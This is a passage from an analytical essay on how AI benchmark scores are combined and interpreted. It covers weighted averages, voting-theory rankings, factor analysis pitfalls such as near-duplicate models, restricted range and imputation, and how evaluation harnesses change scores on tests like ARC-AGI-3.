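These figures count any change in first place, however small the margin. Many entries are near-copies, so some of the 23 leaders may be nearly interchangeable. The 38% therefore shows that first place changes easily, but not that choosing the wrong leader would often leave users much worse off.

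Redundant benchmarks also affect the weights. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, so an equal-weight mean of six benchmarks gives a third of the total weight to what is nearly one measurement. Dropping MMLU-Pro cuts that share to a fifth. When Sha and Zhao dropped it, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. Only about 3% of all pairs of models changed order.

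MMLU-Pro is thus redundant for describing how the whole population of models varies, but it can still determine which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which overlap less, about 8% of model pairs changed order and only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

Even within a single benchmark, an agent with a lower average score can do better in some domains. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, in 32% of pairs of agents the lower-ranked agent beats the higher-ranked one in at least one domain. On faults in the astronomy library astropy, the agent ranked second overall solved 12 of 22 tasks (54.5%) and the agent ranked third solved 17 (77.3%). With counts this small, some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

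Testing firms also change their weights. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, a brief on early results, reported that Astra scored about the same on the index as an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis then changed the index's components. On September 9, it put Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new components probably explain much of that gain, though new runs of the old tests could have contributed. By early November the index had changed again, so its scores from different months are not directly comparable.

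### When two metrics pull in opposite directions

A weighted average works worst when the metrics correlate negatively. Across all 4,576 models, all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, and MATH correlates at about 0.5 with MuSR, which tests combining clues from a long text. But in a subset of 188 models with published scores for each subtask, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, and six of the 15 pairs correlated negatively.

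Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the subset's different mix of model sizes, but their own adjustment for size doesn't support this well. After controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation is still negative in the subset (−0.63) and positive in the full population (0.32). Within the subset, it is also −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

Selection is a more likely explanation. The subset over-represents well-known models, and if models become well known by being strong overall, those in the subset with weaker MuSR scores will tend to have stronger MATH scores. Sha and Zhao also suggest differences in training style as a cause. Whatever the cause, a buyer choosing among those 188 models faces a trade-off between MuSR and MATH that doesn't appear in the full leaderboard.

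The correlation between two metrics limits how well any single score can track both. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the metrics, $r$ their correlation and $c$ the summary score, with all three rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Correlations are then the same as covariances, which add up:

$$\text{corr}(c,s_1)+\text{corr}(c,s_2)=\text{cov}(c,\,s_1+s_2)\le\sqrt{2+2r}$$

The right-hand side is the standard deviation of $s_1+s_2$, and the covariance can't exceed it because $c$ has a standard deviation of 1. The smaller of the two correlations is at most half their sum, so

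$$\min\{\text{corr}(c,s_1),\ \text{corr}(c,s_2)\}\le\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

The equal-weight average of the two rescaled metrics reaches this ceiling. Sha and Zhao prove the result for averages of two metrics with positive weights, but the argument here applies to any summary score, including a mean over all six benchmarks.

For BBH and MMLU-Pro the ceiling is 0.99, so their average loses almost nothing. For MATH and MuSR in the subset it is $\sqrt{0.36/2}$, or 0.42, so even the best compromise accounts for only 18% of the variance in each. Because the formula is for Pearson correlations and −0.64 is a rank correlation, this ceiling applies to models' ranks on the two tests, and only approximately to their scores.

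As the weights move away from equal, the average quickly stops tracking one of the metrics. If MATH gets twice the weight of MuSR, the average correlates at 0.87 with MATH and −0.18 with MuSR, so models with higher averages tend to do slightly worse on MuSR. A plain mean of the percentages can produce these weights unintentionally, because it does so whenever MATH scores vary twice as much as MuSR scores.

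### What a wrong answer costs

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, shows the same problem among leading models in late 2026. It lets a model decline to answer and reports three numbers. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions, including declined ones, that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and declined answers. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining a question neither raises nor lowers it.

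In early November each number had a different leader. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The published figures imply the remaining values for two of these models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
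| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

On questions it can't reliably answer, Fable guesses much more often than Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much an error matters. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $k$ points, Fable scores higher when $k$ is below about 0.5, and Carbon scores higher when it is above. A person who checks every answer might prefer Fable, while a developer whose software acts on the answers automatically would probably prefer Carbon.

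The hallucination rate is a poor summary by itself. It leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a very accurate model has a high rate if it guesses on the few questions it can't answer. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index includes both measurements. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model can therefore offset a ten-point drop in accuracy by cutting its hallucination rate by twenty points, even if a particular user would not accept that exchange.

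### Leaderboards as elections

Some researchers treat the choice of summary as a voting problem. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, point out that ranking by the mean is implicitly utilitarian, and propose rules from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. They distinguish benchmarks that average scores from benchmarks that use only each task's ranking. HELM uses only the rankings and orders models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a task.

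Using rankings avoids the problem of unequal spreads, but it creates another. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible pattern of votes.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y.
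- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Win rates violate the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, and then add a fourth model, S.

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with S added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

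With three models, P and Q each win ten task-by-task comparisons and R wins seven, so P and Q tie. A fourth model, S, loses to Q on all nine tasks but to P on only six. Adding S raises Q to 19 wins and P to 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that doesn't affect the order). Q now leads, although adding S doesn't change how P, Q and R rank against each other on any task.

Deciding each pair by majority vote removes the influence of S, but it gives no ranking in this example because P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

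Zhang and Hardt then tested 18 existing benchmarks and found that the more differently a benchmark's tasks ranked models, the more its overall ranking could shift after irrelevant changes. One such change replaces some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This pulls the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their expected order, so the task has less influence on a ranking by mean score. Zhang and Hardt searched for the largest shift such changes could cause, so typical shifts would be smaller. Still, the result implies that adding tasks to capture more dimensions tends to make a single ranking less stable.

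*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats metrics, instead of tasks, as the voters. It uses HELM's results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with accuracy, response time and answer length as the metrics. It finds at least one cycle like the one above in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, when models are ordered by average rank, adding one model can reverse the order of two others. In world history, for example, adding the inaccurate but fairly fast Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

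Those counts come from a search for problem cases. Across 83 sets of three to five models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The result depended strongly on which metrics voted:

| Metrics | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
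| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics nearly always agree because they all check, in slightly different ways, whether an answer matches the key. In the middle row, two of them can form a majority against the efficiency metric almost every time, which makes the ranking consistent. This is like counting BBH and MMLU-Pro twice. A consistent ranking therefore doesn't show that all the metrics influenced it.

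When majorities conflict, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. The user can then choose from the shortlist based on what matters most in the application.

### When a mean is enough

A mean is adequate when the metrics are highly correlated, because almost any weights then rank the models in the same order. Close competitors need a separate check, since even the leaderboard's near-duplicate benchmarks affected which model came first. If one model leads on every metric, it also leads under any set of positive weights. Otherwise, the tester can calculate the weight at which the order reverses, which was 30% for models A and B, and ask whether any likely user would choose a weight beyond it.

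The weights also have to stay the same while people compare models. A testing firm that replaces some of its benchmarks can avoid a false impression of progress by rescoring the older models on the new set.

Finally, a mean is suitable only if failure is acceptable in every condition. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their average reliability score for this reason, and low consistency across repeated runs can be just as decisive for an agent that works unsupervised. A tester can set a minimum for each critical condition and compare means only among the models that meet it. With a minimum of 60 on long documents, model A would drop out despite its higher mean.

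## Why dimension reduction can mislead for trained models

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study people, but AI models differ from people in ways that affect the method, because developers copy them, train them for particular tests and change the software around them. A component that correctly summarises the models' scores can still mislead readers about what the models can do and why.

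### How scores can correlate without a common ability

Tests can all correlate positively with one another even if no ability is common to all of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued this in 1916, and Krakauer lists the argument among the main challenges to Spearman's theory of general intelligence.

Suppose that models differ in $n$ small abilities, which vary independently and each have a variance of 1. Each test draws on a random share $p$ of them, and a model's score is the sum of its abilities in that share. A test then uses about $pn$ abilities, so its scores have a variance of about $pn$. Two tests have about $p^2n$ abilities in common, which gives them a covariance of $p^2n$. Their correlation is therefore

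$$r \approx \frac{p^2n}{pn} = p$$

If each test uses 730 of 1,000 abilities ($p = 0.73$), two tests share about 533 abilities and their scores have a correlation of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac found the same average correlation between their twelve language-model tests. With twelve tests that each use 730 abilities, the first component would explain 75% of the variance, although only about 2% of the abilities would contribute to all twelve.

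Factor analysis can't detect the difference. If test $j$ draws on a share $p_j$ and test $k$ on a share $p_k$, their scores correlate at $\sqrt{p_jp_k}$. A single factor with loadings $\sqrt{p_j}$ and $\sqrt{p_k}$ would produce the same correlation, so a one-factor model would fit these scores almost perfectly.

The argument's weak point is how large $p$ is. Tests that each use 73% of everything a model can do overlap a lot, and it would be reasonable to call that overlap general ability. But it still wouldn't be a single quantity that a developer could raise.

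Krakauer also mentions mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. Suppose that a model's aptitudes for mathematics and programming, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are unrelated and have equal variance, but each skill gains a fraction $m$ of the other:

$$x_1 = a_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = a_2 + m x_1$$

Solving these equations gives the two skills a correlation of $2m/(1+m^2)$, which is 0.8 when $m = 0.5$. The general factor would then result from learning rather than cause it.

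Shared resources, such as pretraining compute, can have the same effect. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) objects to validating a new "intelligence" benchmark by its correlation with older ones. If the older benchmarks don't measure intelligence, a high correlation is evidence against the new one.

Krakauer removed one such influence, the release date, which explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. Subtracting a linear time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% among 19 models, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So release date alone does not explain the general component. But models released in the same month can still differ greatly in compute, and such differences may explain much of the remaining 77%.

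### Deep or contingent capability

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want many abilities.

AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks, which looks more like the deep world.

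Epoch AI considers the component that separates Claude models from OpenAI's to be slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because training on that data might also improve performance on many other tasks.

An experiment could tell the explanations apart. Suppose that a developer trains a copy of a model on mathematics alone and then runs every test again:

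| Source of the correlations | Expected result of training on mathematics alone |
|---|---|
| One common ability | If the ability rises, every test that depends on it improves |
| Many overlapping abilities | Tests improve to the extent that they use the same abilities as mathematics |
| Mutual reinforcement | Mathematics improves first, and other skills gain with further learning |
| Separate work that developers do at the same time | Only mathematics improves |

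When researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the model also improved on tasks that don't involve reasoning, which is hard to explain if abilities are fully separate. But supervised training on mathematics carried over much less, so a single shared ability doesn't easily explain the results either. Repeating these experiments with other subjects and model families would show which test scores regularly improve together.

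Epoch AI suggests an easier check, which is to find a benchmark of something unusual that models can't have been trained on and see whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known ones a biased sample.

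The reason capabilities improve together matters for forecasting. If they do so only because developers work on each one, improvement across the board can continue only as long as developers can afford that work.

### Near-copies in the rows

Most significance tests assume that the rows of a score matrix are independent, which the many near-copies on the Open LLM Leaderboard are not.

Suppose that 4,500 entries come from 45 base models, with 100 versions of each, and that the choice of base model accounts for 80% of the variance on each of two unrelated benchmarks. The correlation between the benchmarks then has a standard error of about 0.12, the same as with 70 independent models. A formula that treats all 4,500 entries as independent gives 0.015, so a chance correlation of 0.2 would look like overwhelming evidence that the benchmarks are related.

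Near-copies can also create a dimension. If one popular base model is unusually good at following instructions and unusually bad at mathematics, its many descendants alone can produce a component. This component will easily pass a parallel analysis, because shuffling each column removes the dependence between related models.

The simplest remedy is to keep one row per base model, though this makes the table much smaller. Analysts who want to keep all the rows can resample whole model families when they estimate uncertainty and hold out whole families when they test predictions. Hardy and colleagues instead include the contributor as a source of variance in their statistical model.

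Fine-tuning raises a further problem, because it can change what a score means. Sühr and colleagues explain this through measurement invariance. If $X$ is a set of answers, $\xi$ the ability behind them and $g$ a group of models, invariance requires that

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the answers. In words, models with equal ability should give the same pattern of answers, on average, whichever group they belong to.

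MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gains ten percentage points in law through fine-tuning answers about 176 more questions correctly, while one that gains ten points in chemistry answers about 30 more. The first model's average rises almost six times as much, but that isn't evidence that legal training made it more intelligent.

An analyst can check for invariance by estimating the loadings separately for each model family and comparing them. The HarmBench audit did a version of this for single items by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal ability.

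### False factors from pass/fail items

In the earlier example of two pass/fail items, 90% of models pass one and 10% pass the other, and a single ability determines both results. But the Pearson correlation between the items is only 0.11, because the share of models that pass both (0.1) is barely above the share expected if the items were unrelated ($0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$).

Six items are enough to create a false factor. If the same 90% of models pass three items, and the same 10%, all among that 90%, pass the other three, the correlation is 1 within each group of items and 0.11 between the groups. The two largest eigenvalues are 3.33 and 2.67, and the other four are zero. Kaiser's rule keeps two components, and the effective dimensionality is 2.0. After rotation, an analyst might name the factors "basic skills" and "advanced reasoning", although the items differ only in difficulty.

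Real answers are noisier, so the distortion is usually less extreme, but it can still be large. Sha and Zhao estimate that tetrachoric correlations would lower the effective dimensionality of BigCodeBench from 29 to about 16. For benchmarks that give partial credit, their choice of cutoff for a pass changed the result by a factor of up to 2.5. The way they centred the data changed it by a factor of up to four, but didn't affect the order of the benchmarks.

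Analysts can use tetrachoric correlations or an item response model to avoid false difficulty factors. Tetrachoric estimates become unstable when nearly every model passes or fails an item, so it helps to drop such items first. Analysts can also plot each item's loading on the second factor against its pass rate. If the two rise together, the factor probably reflects difficulty.

### Restricted ranges

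Correlations also shrink when an analyst compares only similar models. Suppose that two tests correlate at $r$ in a full population, and that the analyst selects models by their score on one test, so that its standard deviation falls to a fraction $u$ of the original. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.3$, the correlation falls to 0.53.

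This matters for claims that the best models have more varied abilities. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) computed effective dimensionality for all the models on each of three leaderboards, then for the top half by mean score. It was higher for the top half on all three. The last column of the table gives the value expected for the top half if there were only one general factor, scores were normally distributed, and every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated.

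| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Better half | Expected from one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Both versions combined | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench, a mixed suite | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

Selecting the better half is enough to cause increases of about this size, so the figures are not evidence that strong models differ along dimensions that weak models lack.

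The lower correlations are valid for questions about strong models. A general score is less useful for choosing among the ten best models than for comparing GPT-2 with current systems, because the ten best differ much less in general ability. It is a mistake to compare correlations from two groups without checking how widely each group varies. An analyst who knows both standard deviations can use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation in the wider group.

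### Filled-in scores

How analysts fill in missing scores can strengthen or weaken the structure they are looking for. Suppose every model has a score on test A, a random 40% also have a score on test B, and the two tests correlate at 0.5.

| Value used for each missing B score | Correlation after filling the gaps |
|---|---|
| The average of B | 0.32 |
| The value that A predicts | 0.67 |
| The value that A predicts, plus random error of the right size | 0.50 |

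Filling in missing scores with averages weakens the correlation because the filled-in scores don't vary with A. Using predictions instead strengthens it, since predicted scores fall exactly on the fitted line while real scores scatter around it. Epoch AI's method of filling gaps from similar models can also strengthen the correlation.

Adding random error to the filled-in values fixes the bias, and repeating the procedure several times shows how much the results depend on those values. Analysts can also fit a factor model directly to the scores that exist. Neither remedy works in its usual form if developers withhold a score because it is bad. The published scores then misrepresent the missing ones, and the only reliable solution is to run the missing tests.

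### Trade-offs that come from subtraction

Researchers sometimes remove the general component and examine the correlations that remain. When Krakauer did this with five benchmarks and 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, apart from the general component, there is a trade-off between improving on one kind of task and improving on another.

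Most of this negative tendency follows from arithmetic. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so after it was removed, each model's remaining scores summed to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must therefore be below zero on others. With $k$ benchmarks and equal variances, the average correlation between the remaining scores is $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.25 for five benchmarks.

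GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, show how misleading this can be. Krakauer found a correlation of −0.80 between their scores after removing the general component, but +0.47 after removing only the time trend. So models that did better on arithmetic than expected for their release date also tended to do better than expected on science.

A pair of benchmarks can still be informative if its correlation is far from the baseline of −0.25. After the subtraction, the two hardest benchmarks, MATH and GPQA, correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval correlated at +0.53. These pairs might form narrower groups, but 19 models are too few to be confident of that. A factor model with a specific part for each benchmark does not force the remainders to cancel.

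### Structure that moves

Krakauer also analysed four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) separately for each period of model development:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

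Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as specialisation, with some developers turning to models that reason at length before answering. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and with so few, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component explaining about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that the data for this period are too sparse for a parallel analysis and treats the result as descriptive.

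The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has slightly more support but is also uncertain. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.98, so the next period's average of 0.73 could easily be due to chance. Restricted range could also explain it, because correlations would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 without any specialisation if the spread of general ability narrowed to 55% of its earlier width. Average scores were also approaching the ceiling, which left less room for models to differ.

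When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%. The weak early models remain in every later calculation, which keeps the range of ability wide. Comparing periods fairly would require many more models in each, similar spreads of ability, and tests that are still difficult for the strongest models.

The dip in effective dimensionality that Sha and Zhao found among upper-middle models on the Open LLM Leaderboard appears across performance levels, not over time. It is based on far more data, with 500 models in each group. When they repeatedly resampled models from the upper-middle and top groups, the difference in effective dimensionality between the groups averaged 1.08, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.35.

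Restricted range would probably have had the opposite effect, because models are likely to be most tightly packed around the middle of the leaderboard. Near-copies are a more serious concern, because the resampling treated each model as independent. If two popular base models had very different strengths and many descendants in the upper middle, the difference between the families could produce one large component. That would lower the effective dimensionality just as a strong general ability would. Repeating the analysis with one model per base would test this.

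The decline in effective dimensionality that Sha and Zhao found over time on SWE-bench Verified was at least partly a ceiling effect. A task that half the agents solve has a variance of 0.25, while one that 95% solve has a variance of only 0.05. Similarity among the late agents also contributed, since adding one randomly chosen early agent to their group raised effective dimensionality in 86% of trials. Low effective dimensionality in a recent group of agents therefore doesn't show that a benchmark has permanently lost the ability to separate different skills.

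### One model with several scores

The scores in each row of a score matrix depend on the harness, the software around the model, as well as the model itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much this can matter. It places agents in interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

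According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The standard run cost $26,000 and the adapter run cost $19,000. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this run used the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

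The harness can also change how models rank. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed context, and it scored 38.3%. The two GPT-5.6 Sol scores may not be comparable, since they differ nearly fivefold and the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) implies a threefold gain.

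François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. This rule is sensible for a competition, but it doesn't make the scores comparable for a factor analysis. ARC Prize's results table shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which matches the score with the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the score with the adapter. An analyst who copied that column would be comparing models tested under different conditions.

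If a company's harness helps its models on several agent benchmarks, those scores will rise together and could look like a separate "agentic ability". Testers can run a sample of models under both that harness and another, treating each combination of model and harness as its own row. They can then estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from the model, the harness, and some models benefiting more than others from a particular harness.

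Even when the evaluation harness is the same, two copies of a model trained from different random seeds can have noticeably different robustness scores. Researchers therefore need to test several trained copies before drawing a conclusion about a training method, though a buyer only needs results for the copy on sale.

### Abilities that no test samples

No analysis of a score matrix can reveal an ability that none of its tests depend on. Wang compares benchmark scores to X-rays, which reduce a three-dimensional body to fewer dimensions. If models vary along $D$ dimensions and a suite measures $d$ of them, chosen at random, the suite captures, on average, $d/D$ of the variance in their capabilities. A suite with five effective dimensions would capture a quarter of the variance if models varied along twenty. But $D$ is unknown, so testers can't use this formula to calculate how much a real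 suite leaves out.

Wang randomly divided twelve benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times, and compared how each set ranked 148 strong models. The two sets had different top models in 92% of the splits, and on average almost three of the top five models differed. So six benchmarks are a poor guide to which model will rank first on six others. However, some of these differences arise because random error can easily reverse the order of nearly tied models.

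In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. A table with only the two older tests would have made the two models look almost identical. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

More varied suites reduce the problem. Wang found an effective dimensionality of 7.12 in a table of 31 benchmarks covering areas such as coding, writing and agent tasks, compared with 2.11 for the twelve-benchmark suite. Not all of the increase comes from the wider range of tasks, because the two suites were also run on different models. Testers learn most from a new benchmark that requires something the existing ones don't, even if its scores are harder to summarise.

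### When developers train for the test

A correlation between two benchmarks can also weaken because people rely on it. Suppose the benchmarks correlate at 0.9, so testers drop one to save money, and developers then focus on the other. If this targeted training doubles the variance of scores on the remaining benchmark, and the added variance is unrelated to performance on the dropped one, the correlation falls to $0.9/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.64. Testers won't detect the change unless they run the dropped benchmark again.

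The same can happen to a general score. Its weights reflect past correlations, so a benchmark with a high weight was a good sign of broad ability in earlier models. A developer can raise the score by training for that benchmark without improving what the other benchmarks measure.

Targeted training can also strengthen correlations between benchmarks. If a few companies prepare their models for every popular benchmark and others prepare for none, scores on those benchmarks will be correlated across models, even if preparing for one helps with nothing else. An analyst would see a larger general factor and might conclude that capability had become more general.

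Private tests can help detect this if developers have had no chance to train for them. If scores on popular benchmarks agree with one another but no longer predict scores on the private tests, preparation is a likely cause. Sühr and colleagues mention that researchers can also fine-tune every model on the test's type of task before comparing them, so that differences in preparation matter less. This has no close equivalent in human testing. Researchers can also keep the training data the same and change one part of the training at a time.
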